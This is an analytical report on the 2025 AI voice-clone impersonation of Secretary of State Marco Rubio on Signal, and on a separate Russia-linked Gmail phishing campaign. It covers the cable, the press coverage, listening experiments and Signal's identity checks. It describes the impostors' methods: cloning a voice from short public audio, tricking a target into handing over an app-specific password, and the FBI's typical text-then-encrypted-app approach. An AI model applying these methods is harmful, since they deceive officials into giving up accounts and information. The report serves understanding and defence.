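# The 2025 AI voice impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio

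## What the State Department cable recorded

In mid-June 2025 an unknown person or group opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted a member of Congress, the governor of a US state, three foreign ministers and possibly others, with text and voice messages that the State Department described as AI-generated. On 3 July the department warned its posts around the world in an internal diplomatic cable. The Washington Post disclosed the cable on 8 July in John Hudson and Hannah Natanson's report *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. The coverage that followed did not include the recordings or the recipients' names, so most of what the public knows comes from the passages of one leaked document that reporters chose to quote.

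According to the department, the voice messages were voice clones, which are synthetic speech that AI generates from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. A voice clone is one kind of deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Recordings of Rubio are easy to find. The New York Times noted in *State Dept. Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Rubio, Official Says* (2025) that he had been a senator and a presidential candidate before joining the cabinet, and that he appears on television constantly.

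### Rubio, Signal and the March leak

That summer, Rubio was both secretary of state and interim national security adviser, a post he had held since May that made him the president's main foreign policy aide inside the White House. He also held two lesser acting posts, at the US Agency for International Development and the National Archives.

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Officials in the United States and elsewhere therefore use it for personal and professional conversations, as do many journalists and foreign policy analysts.

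Rubio's own use of Signal became public in March 2025. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, set up a Signal group to discuss coming US strikes on the Houthi militia in Yemen and mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. The group also included Rubio, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It was called "Houthi PC small group", according to a letter to the National Archives from Democracy Forward (2026), a legal organisation that has sued for the administration's Signal records. Goldberg published the story on 24 March. President Trump removed Waltz some weeks later and gave Rubio the job.

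The leak ended most national security group meetings on Signal, Hudson and Natanson reported, but individual officials kept using the app. Rubio was one of them. In June 2026 the State Department released records of 13 more group chats from the first half of 2025, which Gilmour (2026) described in *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats, Records Show*. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff administered one group, which included Rubio and Hegseth and deleted its messages after eight hours. Rubio and two aides continued another chat after Trump told reporters in April that officials should perhaps not use Signal. The White House answered that Signal is an approved app that comes pre-loaded on government phones.

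Those records were still secret in June 2025, but the March chat was public, and anyone who had followed the news knew that Rubio talked to colleagues on Signal. A message from him there would not have looked odd. We don't know whether the impostor chose the app for that reason.

### From the cable to the newspapers

Diplomatic cables are formal written messages between Washington and its embassies and consulates. The National Archives' *Foreign Service Friday! The Telegram* (2011) explains that the name comes from the cable wires that carried most telegrams until the 1960s. Every cable from Washington carries the secretary of state's signature to show that it has been officially vetted, though the secretary personally sees few of them, according to KUNC's *Diplomatic Cables* (2010). A State Department handbook from the 2000s allowed only the Staff Secretariat, the office that manages the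 secretary's paperwork, to clear messages sent to all posts at once. If these practices still held in 2025, the cable warning of the impersonation carried Rubio's name, and the Staff Secretariat had approved its wording.

The impostor created the account in mid-June, but no report gives the exact day. Nor does any report give the day the department found out, so the delay between discovery and warning is unknown. The cable is dated Thursday, 3 July. The Post published its story the following Tuesday. By early that afternoon the Associated Press was reporting from its own copy of the cable, in Lee (2025), *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. Reuters journalists saw the cable the same day and quoted it in *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. CBS News also obtained it for *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State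 Department cable shows*. The longest quotations are in Hansler's CNN report, *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*.

These reports overlap heavily, and when they quote the same sentence, the wording is almost identical. This is good evidence that the cable is genuine and that the reporters copied it accurately. But because all the quotations come from the same text, their agreement is not evidence that the department was right.

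### What the department told its diplomats

The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal users choose their own display names, so a name does not prove who the user is. This one looked like a department email address, but Hudson and Natanson noted that it was not Rubio's real address.

The department wrote that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals", with the goal of "gaining access to information or accounts". Deceiving people into giving up information or access is called phishing. The FBI, which had warned in May 2025 about impersonators of senior US officials, calls it smishing when it comes by text message and vishing when it comes by voice memo, and keeps "spear phishing" for emails aimed at particular people or groups. The FBI explained that an intruder who controls one account can use it to get into others, by writing to the owner's contacts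 as someone they trust. Access to those contacts would be enough to make a foreign minister's account valuable.

No quoted passage contains a request for a password, a verification code, a document or money. The department seems to have inferred the impersonator's aim at least partly from earlier cases. It told its diplomats that the effort resembled impersonations of senior officials that the FBI had investigated.

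The department wrote in the cable that there was "no direct cyber threat to the department from this campaign", but that "information shared with a third party could be exposed if targeted individuals are compromised". Foreign ministers and members of Congress hold information that American diplomats have shared with them, and an intruder in one of their accounts could read it. This explains why a cable about five people outside the department went to every embassy, with advice that staff might warn their contacts and instructions for reporting further attempts.

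Hudson and Natanson reported, without a direct quotation, that the cable also mentioned the impersonation of other State Department staff by email. In the longer quotations in Hansler's report, the department describes "two distinct campaigns" that between them used email and commercial messaging apps, and it attributes the email campaign to a different actor from the one who impersonated Rubio. CBS News adds that the cable listed further cases from the past few years in which someone had impersonated department accounts. The email impersonations of staff were probably part of that other campaign or among those older cases, and nothing in the quoted text connects them to the Rubio impostor.

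### Counting the messages

How many people heard the fake voice? The cable, as quoted, gives a minimum and little else.

The department wrote that the impostor contacted "at least five" people, so there may have been others besides the three foreign ministers, the governor and the member of Congress it listed. Lee's report has a senator in place of the member of Congress, and the phrase the other reporters quote could refer to a member of either chamber. The department described the messages in a single sentence, writing that the impostor left Signal voicemails for "at least two targeted individuals" and "in one instance" sent a text message asking the recipient to move to Signal.

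The sentence describes at least two voicemails and one text message, but it accounts for only two or three of the five recipients, because the person who got the text may also have got a voicemail. No quotation describes how the impostor reached the others. They may have received voicemails too, since "at least two" sets no upper limit. There is also no indication of who received which message, so both known voicemails could have gone to foreign ministers, or both to the Americans.

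News reports sometimes filled these gaps. An early version of the Reuters story, published by GDN Online as *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers*, said the text message was sent in "a third instance", which would mean a third person. The later Reuters version has "in one instance", as do the direct quotations elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reported that the impostor left voice and text messages for at least five people. The quoted passages support contact with five people but voicemails for only two.

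The text message was probably an ordinary phone message rather than a Signal message, because it invited the recipient to Signal. Hudson and Natanson also wrote that the impostor used both text messaging and the app. Phishing attempts often start on one channel and then move the target to another, as the FBI had pointed out in its May warning.

The quoted sentence about the voicemails does not mention AI. The term appears in the sentence about the impostor's likely aim, where the department takes the use of AI as given and refers to "AI-generated text and voice messages". Readers have reasonably combined the two sentences and concluded that the voicemails contained a cloned voice. Hudson and Natanson also cited a senior US official for their statement that AI software had mimicked both Rubio's voice and his writing style. But no report quotes any reasoning for the claim that AI was used.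 Someone may have analysed a recording, a recipient may have thought the voice sounded wrong, or the department may have assumed AI because the FBI had been warning about it for weeks. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the text message was AI-generated.

### The Russia-linked Gmail campaign

The second of the "two distinct campaigns" began in April 2025. A "Russia-linked cyber actor", in the department's words, targeted the personal Gmail accounts of think tank scholars, journalists, former officials, and activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe. The actor posed as a fictitious State Department official, invited the targets to a meeting, and tried to persuade them to link an outside application to their Gmail. Linking it would "almost certainly" have given the actor lasting access to their mail. According to Reuters, the messages carried the logos of the department's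 technology bureau and copied in a fake "@state.gov" address, and the department was struck by how well the actor knew its naming conventions and internal documents.

Here, unlike in the Rubio case, outsiders had published a detailed account. Hansler noted that the activity matched what Google and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had described in June. The Citizen Lab's report, Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025), *Same Sea, New Phish*, describes how one target, the British Russia expert Keir Giles, was deceived. On 22 May a "Claudie S. Weber" wrote to Giles from a Gmail address to propose a consultation, copying four state.gov addresses. The researchers could find no trace of such an official. They think the attacker made up the copied addresses too, knowing that the department's mail server accepts messages to nonexistent addresses without returning an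 error.

When Giles replied that the date might not suit, "Weber" suggested registering for a State Department guest platform instead, for future use. The attacker sent an official-looking PDF with instructions for creating an app-specific password, a 16-character code that lets an older mail program into a Google account without the usual second login check. The PDF presented the code as a way into the department's platform, but it gave whoever held it access to Giles's own mailbox. Over several weeks and more than ten exchanges, Giles created and sent several such codes, until Google noticed and locked the accounts.

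The State Department said that industry partners had traced this campaign to an actor associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Google was more cautious in its published attribution. In *What's in an ASP?*, Roncone and Shields (2025) called the group a likely Russian state-sponsored actor and linked it only "with low confidence" to APT29, the hacking group that US officials associate with the SVR.

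The cable covers both campaigns, but the department did not extend the Russian attribution to the Rubio impersonation. It called the campaigns distinct, and CBS News described them as unrelated. According to Reuters, neither the cable nor US officials named a suspect in the Rubio case. The methods also had little in common. The Gmail operators invented an obscure official and spent weeks on a single target, whereas Rubio's impostor used one of the best-known names in the government and left voicemails. None of this rules out Russian involvement, but the cable provides no evidence of it.

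### The limits of the document

No published copy of the cable has come to light, so its text is known only through press quotations. The unquoted parts might settle some of the questions above, such as who received the voicemails. The drafters may also have left such details out, since they were writing a warning and a consul in another country needed to know what to look out for, not how anyone had analysed a recording.

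The cable of 3 July shows what the department believed that day and was willing to tell its whole diplomatic service. It does not show how the department concluded that the impostor had used AI, or what the messages said beyond the one invitation to Signal. Officials declined to discuss the messages' contents with the Post. The department's view may also have changed after the cable, since on 8 July it was "currently investigating the matter".

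## What officials said, and what news reports got wrong

On 8 July, the day the story broke, two senior officials spoke to the Associated Press anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter. Two days later, Rubio discussed it with reporters in Malaysia. Apart from the cable, these remarks are most of what the government has said publicly about how the attempts went and what the impostor wanted.

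### Two anonymous assessments

One of the officials told Lee that the hoaxes were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The other said the department still thought it "prudent" to advise all its employees and foreign governments, particularly as foreign actors were increasingly trying to compromise information security. This was a general reason for caution, and the official did not accuse any country of this impersonation.

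"Unsuccessful" is Lee's paraphrase, and it could mean that nobody replied, or that people replied without revealing anything. The official did not explain how the department knew. It would mostly have had to rely on what the recipients said, and a foreign minister who had passed something sensitive to a stranger might not want to tell US officials. The department also could not know how recipients it had not found had reacted. It had an interest in playing the episode down, and an anonymous official would not be held publicly accountable if the assurance turned out to be wrong.

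The assurance may still be true. No recipient has publicly admitted to being fooled, and no report describes a stolen account or a leaked document. But the recipients' names never came out, so reporters could not ask them. Hudson and Natanson wrote that it was unclear whether any of the officials had responded to the impostor, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that operations like this do not need sophisticated actors and often succeed because officials are careless about data security.

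Later accounts made the impersonation sound either less or more serious than officials had. CPO Magazine's *Secretary of State Rubio Impersonated With AI Deepfakes Targeting Officials* attributed the anonymous official's phrase to the State Department and reported that the department had also called the messages "no threat" to US officials. The department had actually said that it saw no direct cyber threat to itself, and it warned that information could leak through other people's accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI impersonation of US senator sparks national security concerns* (2025) quoted the cable as describing "sophisticated manipulation", but the Post, the AP and Reuters quoted no such phrase from it.

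### Rubio in Kuala Lumpur

Rubio was in Kuala Lumpur on 10 July for meetings with Southeast Asian foreign ministers. He told journalists there that the problem was not new, as Psaledakis reported in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators* (2025). He said that "within days of becoming secretary of state", a job he took on 21 January, foreign ministers had been calling the department "asking if I had just texted them".

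If Rubio remembered this correctly, someone was using his name about five months before the Signal account appeared. He gave no numbers and did not suggest that it was the same person. Although he blamed "AI and fake stuff", he was describing texts, so his story is not evidence of an earlier voice clone. The ministers thought the texts might be real and called his department to check. The department may have learned of the June messages in the same way, but no official has confirmed that.

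Rubio said his "sense" was that the real targets were the people receiving the messages, whom the impostor hoped to "trick" into "a call or whatever". He added that nobody knew what the impostor would do with such a call. His view fits the department's view that the impostor was after the recipients' information or accounts, but he offered no new evidence for it. He expected more such incidents, involving other people's voices as well as his own.

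He also said that he generally communicates with his counterparts around the world through official channels, precisely to avoid this kind of thing.

### Rubio's own use of Signal

Evidence that came out later about Rubio's use of Signal is awkward for him but doesn't quite contradict that last remark. He had said "generally" and was speaking only about foreign counterparts, while the evidence concerns American colleagues.

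The screenshots that the State Department released in June 2026 are undated, but the department probably collected them in July or August 2025, within weeks of his remarks. According to Democracy Forward's *New Evidence of Potential Unlawful Destruction and Removal of Important Federal Records* (2026), they show that besides the group with the eight-hour timer, Rubio belonged to one with 17 members, including the vice president and the White House chief of staff, in which messages vanished after a week. Other groups had names such as "Iran/Ukraine Planning" and "State USAID". In several chats he appears to be present on two or more devices, which led Democracy Forward to suspect that he was using a phone the government did not issue.

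None of the Signal group members Democracy Forward identified is a foreign official. But its request covered Signal groups, so the records don't show whether Rubio also wrote to individual foreign ministers on Signal. Democracy Forward is also suing the State Department, which might dispute its inference about the phones.

Officials also made sworn statements in the lawsuit. On 21 July 2025, eleven days after Rubio's remarks, the department installed LeapXpert software on his government phone to preserve his Signal messages. The next day, the department's records officer declared under penalty of perjury that Rubio "does not use the auto-delete functions" of such apps when sending messages that may include federal records. Another official repeated the assurance to the court on 9 September. These statements are hard to reconcile with the screenshots, because a Signal group's timer applies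 to every member's messages, no matter who set it. The declaration could be literally true only if nothing Rubio wrote in those groups counted as a federal record.

The Atlantic's *Marco Rubio’s Disappearing Signal Chat*, published in July 2026, cited one anonymous person familiar with the exchange, who said that about two months after the September declaration, Rubio himself had turned on automatic deletion in a chat with other senior officials. A department official, also anonymous, disputed that Rubio did this regularly but could not address this case.

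By the spring of 2026, the department had dropped its denial. In a settlement disclosure quoted in Raw Story's *Rubio's lawyers retreat in court* (2026), it said only that software on Rubio's phone captured messages whether or not they were set to delete.

Rubio may well have used only official channels with foreign ministers, but his own statement is the only evidence for this. A minister who received a Signal message in June 2025 could not have relied on that rule, because Rubio announced it publicly only after the impersonation. The minister would, however, have known from the news that Rubio had been in the Signal chat about strikes on the Houthis.

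### How the story changed in the retelling

The most serious error in later coverage was the claim that Russia was suspected of the impersonation. Cybernews' *Russian actors suspected of AI deepfakes impersonating US State Secretary Marco Rubio* (2025) opens by attributing this suspicion to the State Department, but a few lines later describes the culprit as "an unknown bad actor". The article also highlights the department's remark about an actor with "extensive knowledge" of its naming conventions. That remark was about the separate Gmail campaign, which Cybernews calls "another deepfake attack" even though it relied on emails and a PDF.

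CPO Magazine likewise placed the suspect in Russia, citing an anonymous source who had spoken to the Post. But the Post article, by Hudson and Natanson, reported that US authorities did not know who was responsible, and mentioned Russia only in a passage about Russian agents who had posed as Ukraine's security service. Singh's *Cybersecurity Scare* (2025) tied the fake voice to Russian actors in the summary at the top, although the body of the article kept the two campaigns separate.

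The mistake could have come from a hurried reading of Reuters, which reported that neither the cable nor officials had identified a suspect, then mentioned the April campaign and its Russia-linked hacker in the same sentence. An expert's comment then made the mistake seem better supported. Cybernews and CPO Magazine both quoted Steve Cobb, the security chief of SecurityScorecard, who said the Russian link was unsurprising because Eastern Europe is a hub for malicious cyber activity, but cited no evidence from the Rubio case.

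Some outlets also reported attempts as successes. The Pakistani broadcaster Geo ran Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025), but in the article the impostor only contacts people and leaves voicemails, and nobody is tricked. Alex Quilici, who runs the call-blocking company YouMail, made the same assumption in a comment to CPO Magazine that began "If AI can fool senators, government officials, and foreign ministers".

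Quilici noticed that the impostor had sent messages rather than made live calls, which several headline writers missed. The full headlines of Mediaite's *Marco Rubio Imposter Calling High-Level Officials Using AI-Generated Voice* and ASIS International's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* both mention calls. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that someone had used AI to "place calls" to ministers and that the State Department had confirmed it. *Purported AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes the opening paragraph of that report. The quoted passages of the cable mention voicemails but describe no conversation, though the impostor may have called first and got no answer.

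The impostor would have needed less skill to leave voicemails than to hold conversations. Someone leaving a voicemail needs one prepared recording and can redo it until it sounds right. A conversation requires a fake voice that can answer unexpected questions without an odd delay. Farid told the Post that voicemails work particularly well because they are not interactive.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that the impostor "created a fraudulent email address" at state.gov to gain access to private communications. The address was only the display name of the Signal account. Control of a working state.gov mailbox would have meant a breach of the department's own systems. That would have been far more serious, and the department's assurance about direct threats seems to rule it out.

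The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor of AI incidents that gathers news stories automatically and adds summaries labelled as AI-generated. The summary in its entry *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* wrongly names the victim as Antony Blinken, who had left office in January 2025. The entry lists 15 Japanese articles. Five of their headlines name Rubio, but nine give only his title, so the AI system that wrote the summary probably took Blinken's name from its training data.

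The monitor has at least two other entries on the affair, so anyone using it to count incidents could count this one three times. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* gets the name and office right. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Marco Rubio in Political Scams* (2025) calls him a US senator, though he had left the Senate to join the cabinet, and says the deepfakes also spread misinformation online. Nothing in the cable suggests that they did. The summary may have included details from an unrelated fake video from March 2025, in which Rubio appeared to threaten Ukraine's access to Starlink satellite internet. The OECD warns on these pages that the information does not represent its official views.

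The AP wrote that the impostor had contacted a US senator, while the cable refers to a member of Congress. This is probably not an error, since every senator is a member of Congress.

### Whether AI use is established

Nearly all the coverage treats the use of AI as a fact. The evidence is the department's assertion in the cable and the account of a senior US official cited by the Post. None of the coverage includes a recording, a transcript or a forensic analysis.

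The AI Incident Database is more guarded. Its editors used "Purported" in the entry's title and wrote that the impostor "reportedly" used voice cloning. This is probably their usual practice rather than a particular doubt about Rubio's case, because they describe two other voice-cloning incidents on the same page in similar terms. Reporting on the incident is based largely on the same cable, so the 23 news reports attached to the entry are not 23 independent confirmations. Two of the Japanese outlets in the OECD list also ran a cautious headline, describing the voice as possibly AI-generated.

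There are still good reasons to believe the department's claim that the messages used AI. Unlike journalists, the department was in a position to talk to recipients and perhaps hear the voicemails. It made the claim in an internal warning to diplomats, who needed accurate information, and it had no obvious motive to invent it. The other explanations would also have required more work. A skilled mimic could have recorded the messages, or someone could have stitched them together from Rubio's speeches, but cloning a voice from public recordings was already cheap and easy. The FBI had described impersonators doing this only weeks before.

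That FBI warning is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that AI was used, since anyone who heard a strange voicemail from Rubio in June 2025 would have thought of AI first. Everyone who vouched for the claim worked in the government, and none of them explained how they knew. In Kuala Lumpur, Rubio assumed that AI had been used but did not mention any analysis. Farid's explanation of how easily someone could have done it is not evidence that someone did. In May, the Wall Street Journal had reported only that the voice in a similar impersonation of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, "may have been" AI-generated, according to Lee's summary. Cybernews later dropped that qualification.

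The voicemails probably contained a cloned voice. The evidence would be much stronger if a government laboratory confirmed this or outside specialists could examine a recording. The claim that AI wrote the text messages is weaker, because a person can imitate Rubio's writing style without software, and a short invitation to join Signal has little style to analyse.

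## Experiments on cloned voices, and how identity works on Signal

Nobody outside the case can test the Rubio voicemails, but researchers have tested other voice clones made with cheap commercial software. Listeners often mistook them for the real speaker.

### How a voice clone is made

Voice-cloning software uses a model that has learned how people speak from many recordings. Given a sample of one person's speech, the model captures traits of that voice, such as its pitch and accent, and uses them to read typed text aloud, even if the person never said those words.

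Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. The only obstacle he mentioned was a button the user clicks to claim they have the speaker's permission.

Product tests broadly support him. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the testers could use those four products to "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio, with no technical check to stop them. An NBC News report carried by NBC Miami counted five products with weak safeguards, because the testers had also got past a stricter check at Resemble AI. Only Descript, which makes the user record a specific statement of consent, had a somewhat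 effective barrier.

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reported a new test of one of the six companies, Speechify. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), testers cloned the voices of a private individual and former president Joe Biden, and Speechify still relied mainly on a checkbox for consent. The complaint asks regulators to act against Speechify, so it is one-sided, and it doesn't show whether the other five companies have improved.

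No report names the software that Rubio's impostor used. Better consent checks would probably have hindered an amateur, but an intelligence service could run its own model without such checks.

### What listeners can hear

Farid also helped run one of the main listening experiments. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 people online and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell the listeners that some of the voices were synthetic.

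When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people who sounded alike, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. On average they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Earlier studies cited by the researchers found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but with less advanced synthetic voices.

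A minister playing a voicemail in June 2025 was probably more like someone in the first group. The minister would naturally have wondered whether the speaker was Rubio, and would have decided by comparing the voice with a memory of Rubio's.

Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The study had three experiments, each with 50 native English speakers living in Britain. Two of the experiments included clones of 40 real speakers, and each voice read a single sentence. The table shows how often listeners in the two studies judged a voice to be human.

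| Experiment | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 70% | 72% |

The gap between clones and real voices was not statistically significant in either of the British experiments. A more sensitive analysis, which allowed for listeners' general tendency to answer "human", found no ability to tell them apart in the first experiment and only a slight ability in the second.

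The two teams prepared their recordings differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Lavan and colleagues gave the software about four minutes of speech per person. They also removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, real and cloned, and regenerated clones that had obvious faults. The American study had only six recordings that every listener classified correctly. All six were real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums" of the kind the British team had removed. But someone preparing a fake voicemail can also discard bad attempts, so the British procedure is not unrealistic.

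These are averages, and individual clones varied a good deal. Some sounded more real than recordings of the people they imitated, and others sounded much less real. We therefore can't judge how good the clone of Rubio was from a good average for commercial clones.

The British team's remaining experiment compared real voices with AI voices that weren't modelled on any particular person. Listeners judged 81% of the real voices to be human, but only 62% when the same recordings appeared alongside clones. The researchers suggest that convincing fakes made people doubt their judgements. Warnings about fake Rubio messages might similarly make diplomats doubt a real one.

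*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a paper from March 2026, reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make the listeners better at identifying it. The researchers hope that more targeted training could still work, but until someone shows that it does, telling officials to listen more carefully is poor protection.

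### From the laboratory to a minister's phone

Farid's own experiment gives some support to his point that a listener can't interact with a voicemail. Listeners judged clips more accurately when they were longer, and when the speech was spontaneous rather than read from a script. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although the test was too small to separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions. The recipient of a voicemail would have to call back to do that, and a call to the same account would only reach the impostor.

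The experiments may still overstate how easily Rubio's acquaintances would be fooled, since most of the test voices belonged to strangers. Lavan and colleagues point out that people recognise the voices of friends and partners very reliably, but are less reliable with voices they know only slightly. A clone that fools strangers may therefore fail with someone who knows the speaker well. It is hard to say how well the foreign ministers knew Rubio's voice. He had been in office for about five months, and some may have heard him mostly on television, while others may have spoken to him often. The member of Congress could have been a former colleague.

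Many foreign ministers are not native English speakers and might miss an oddity in a cloned voice's accent or rhythm that an American would notice. The British experiments excluded non-native speakers, so they offer no evidence on this.

Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory, where they pay less attention to the voice. People in a listening test concentrate on the voice because the researchers have asked them to judge it, whereas a minister may play a message between meetings and think only about what it says. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace similarly told Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, that people often make decisions while multitasking and under pressure. She also said that the Rubio attempt had failed because it missed such a moment, but offered no evidence about how any recipient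 reacted.

Unlike laboratory listeners, recipients could ask why the secretary of state was leaving them a voicemail on Signal, or have their staff call his office. An unnamed official who called the hoaxes "not very sophisticated" may have meant that the approach was clumsy, rather than referring to the sound of the voice.

Cloning software has also advanced since these studies. The British team collected its data in October 2024, and the American study appeared in March 2025, so an impostor working in June 2025 may have had better tools than either team.

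### What encryption proves on Signal

The impostor needed both a convincing voice and an account that could pass for Rubio's. Signal's encryption did not prevent this, because it is designed to keep outsiders from reading messages.

When someone registers, the app creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026), written for Signal, compares the public key to the address of a locked mailbox and the private key to the key that opens it. Anyone can put a letter in, but only the owner can take it out. The private key stays on the owner's device, and Signal has no copy.

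Signal's end-to-end encryption prevents anyone between two phones from reading or altering a message, but it doesn't show a minister who is holding the other phone. The impostor's messages had the same protection as Rubio's would have had.

The display name doesn't prove who someone is either, because users can choose any name they like. Signal encrypts user profiles, so it cannot see these names and could not search its records for accounts called "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal also has unique usernames, but these only help people find each other, and the other person in a chat sees the display name instead.

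A new user also needs a phone number. By default, Signal hides this number from people who have not already saved it, so a stranger's account may show nothing a recipient could look up except a name. The default settings also let anyone who knows a user's number find and message that person's account. Farid told the Post that the impersonation is easy once an attacker has the numbers linked to officials' Signal accounts. No report explains how the impostor got the ministers' contact details.

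### Message requests and safety numbers

Since August 2020, Signal users have been able to screen first messages from people outside their contacts. *Accept the unexpected* (jlund, 2020), a post on Signal's blog, announced the feature, which shows the sender's chosen name and lets the recipient accept, delete or block the request. A request from "Rubio" would have given a minister who had saved his real number good reason for suspicion, because it meant the sender was using a different account, but a minister who had never been in touch with him on Signal had nothing to compare it with.

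The request also lists any groups that the two accounts share. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, says a shared group might add legitimacy but cannot replace checking the sender's identity through a trusted channel. A foreign minister who saw no shared groups would have learned very little, because the real Rubio might not have shared any either.

After accepting a request, the recipient can view a safety number, a code that both people in a chat can see and compare. Signal warns in *What is a safety number?* that it "does not verify anyone's identity", but recommends on another help page comparing safety numbers to verify who someone is. Whether this works depends on how people compare them. If a minister asks for the number inside the suspicious chat, the impostor can supply it and it will match. The minister could instead ask for it through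 Rubio's office, where the impostor can't answer, but could then also just ask the office whether Rubio had written.

### What Signal has changed

Signal added warnings in May 2026 after a different kind of impersonation. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reported that attackers calling themselves "Signal Support" had asked German politicians, officials and journalists for the codes that protect their accounts. The targets included a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service.

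Signal now shows the notice "Name not verified" and asks for a second confirmation before a user accepts a message request, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*. The notice would have been useful to the people the Rubio impersonator contacted. But Signal does not verify anyone's name, so a real official messaging someone for the first time would presumably get the same label, and users may learn to ignore it.

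In August 2026 Signal introduced automatic key verification, which checks that the public key linked to a phone number is the same one everybody else sees. This would expose an attacker who had secretly swapped the key. If the check succeeds, the user sees a green tick and the words "Encryption verified". An impostor's account could pass, because its key does belong to its number. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* states that the feature does not prevent impersonation, but a hurried user could easily mistake the tick for proof of identity.

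Signal recommends that users confirm a contact's identity themselves by giving trusted contacts a private nickname, checking through another channel, or making a video call and using a code word agreed in advance.

### Should officials use it at all?

Farid said the affair showed "precisely why you shouldn't use Signal or other insecure channels for official government business", though nothing suggests that anyone broke Signal's encryption. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made the point more precisely, telling Goldman that Signal protects the content of messages but lacks a mechanism for verifying identity, and that senior officials should stick to secure government channels.

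Officials can reasonably answer that they use the app for its encryption. If they switched to ordinary text messages, they would lose that protection and be no safer from impostors. An impostor can use a false name on any channel that doesn't check identities. The invented State Department official in the Gmail campaign needed only an email address, and the Rubio impostor apparently sent at least one ordinary text message.

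Farid's advice makes more sense if the alternative is a system where the government issues accounts, so a stranger can't open one in the secretary's name. That would work well between American officials. Foreign ministers and state governors probably wouldn't have accounts, so the practical equivalent for them is a call arranged between the two offices.

Even then, Rubio's staying off Signal would not stop somebody else from using his name there.

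## Similar cases and the government's response

Impostors imitated several senior American officials in 2025, including Rubio. The FBI warned the public about the practice on 15 May, a month before the Signal account in Rubio's name appeared, and issued a longer warning on 19 December.

### The FBI's two warnings

In May, the FBI said the activity dated back to April 2025. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials or their contacts. One trick was to send them a malicious link that supposedly led to another messaging platform.

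By December the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023, according to its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). CyberScoop pointed out in *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* that some of it would therefore have taken place under President Biden. The impostors had posed as White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances.

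The December warning describes a typical approach. The impostor usually starts with an ordinary text message and, after a brief exchange on a subject the target knows well, asks almost immediately to continue on an encrypted app. There the impostor might ask about trade or security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that a company is considering the target for its board. The impostor may then request a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to someone the target knows, or an authentication code that gives access to the target's contact list. With a stolen contact list, the impostor can approach new targets, posing as the last victim or as someone else they would expect to hear from.

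| Stage | Typical approach, according to the FBI | Rubio impostor, as far as reported |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Ordinary text message | At least one text and two Signal voicemails |
| Change of app | Almost immediate | The text invited the recipient to Signal |
| Conversation | Familiar topics, then flattering offers | None reported |
| Requests | Codes, documents, money or introductions | None reported |

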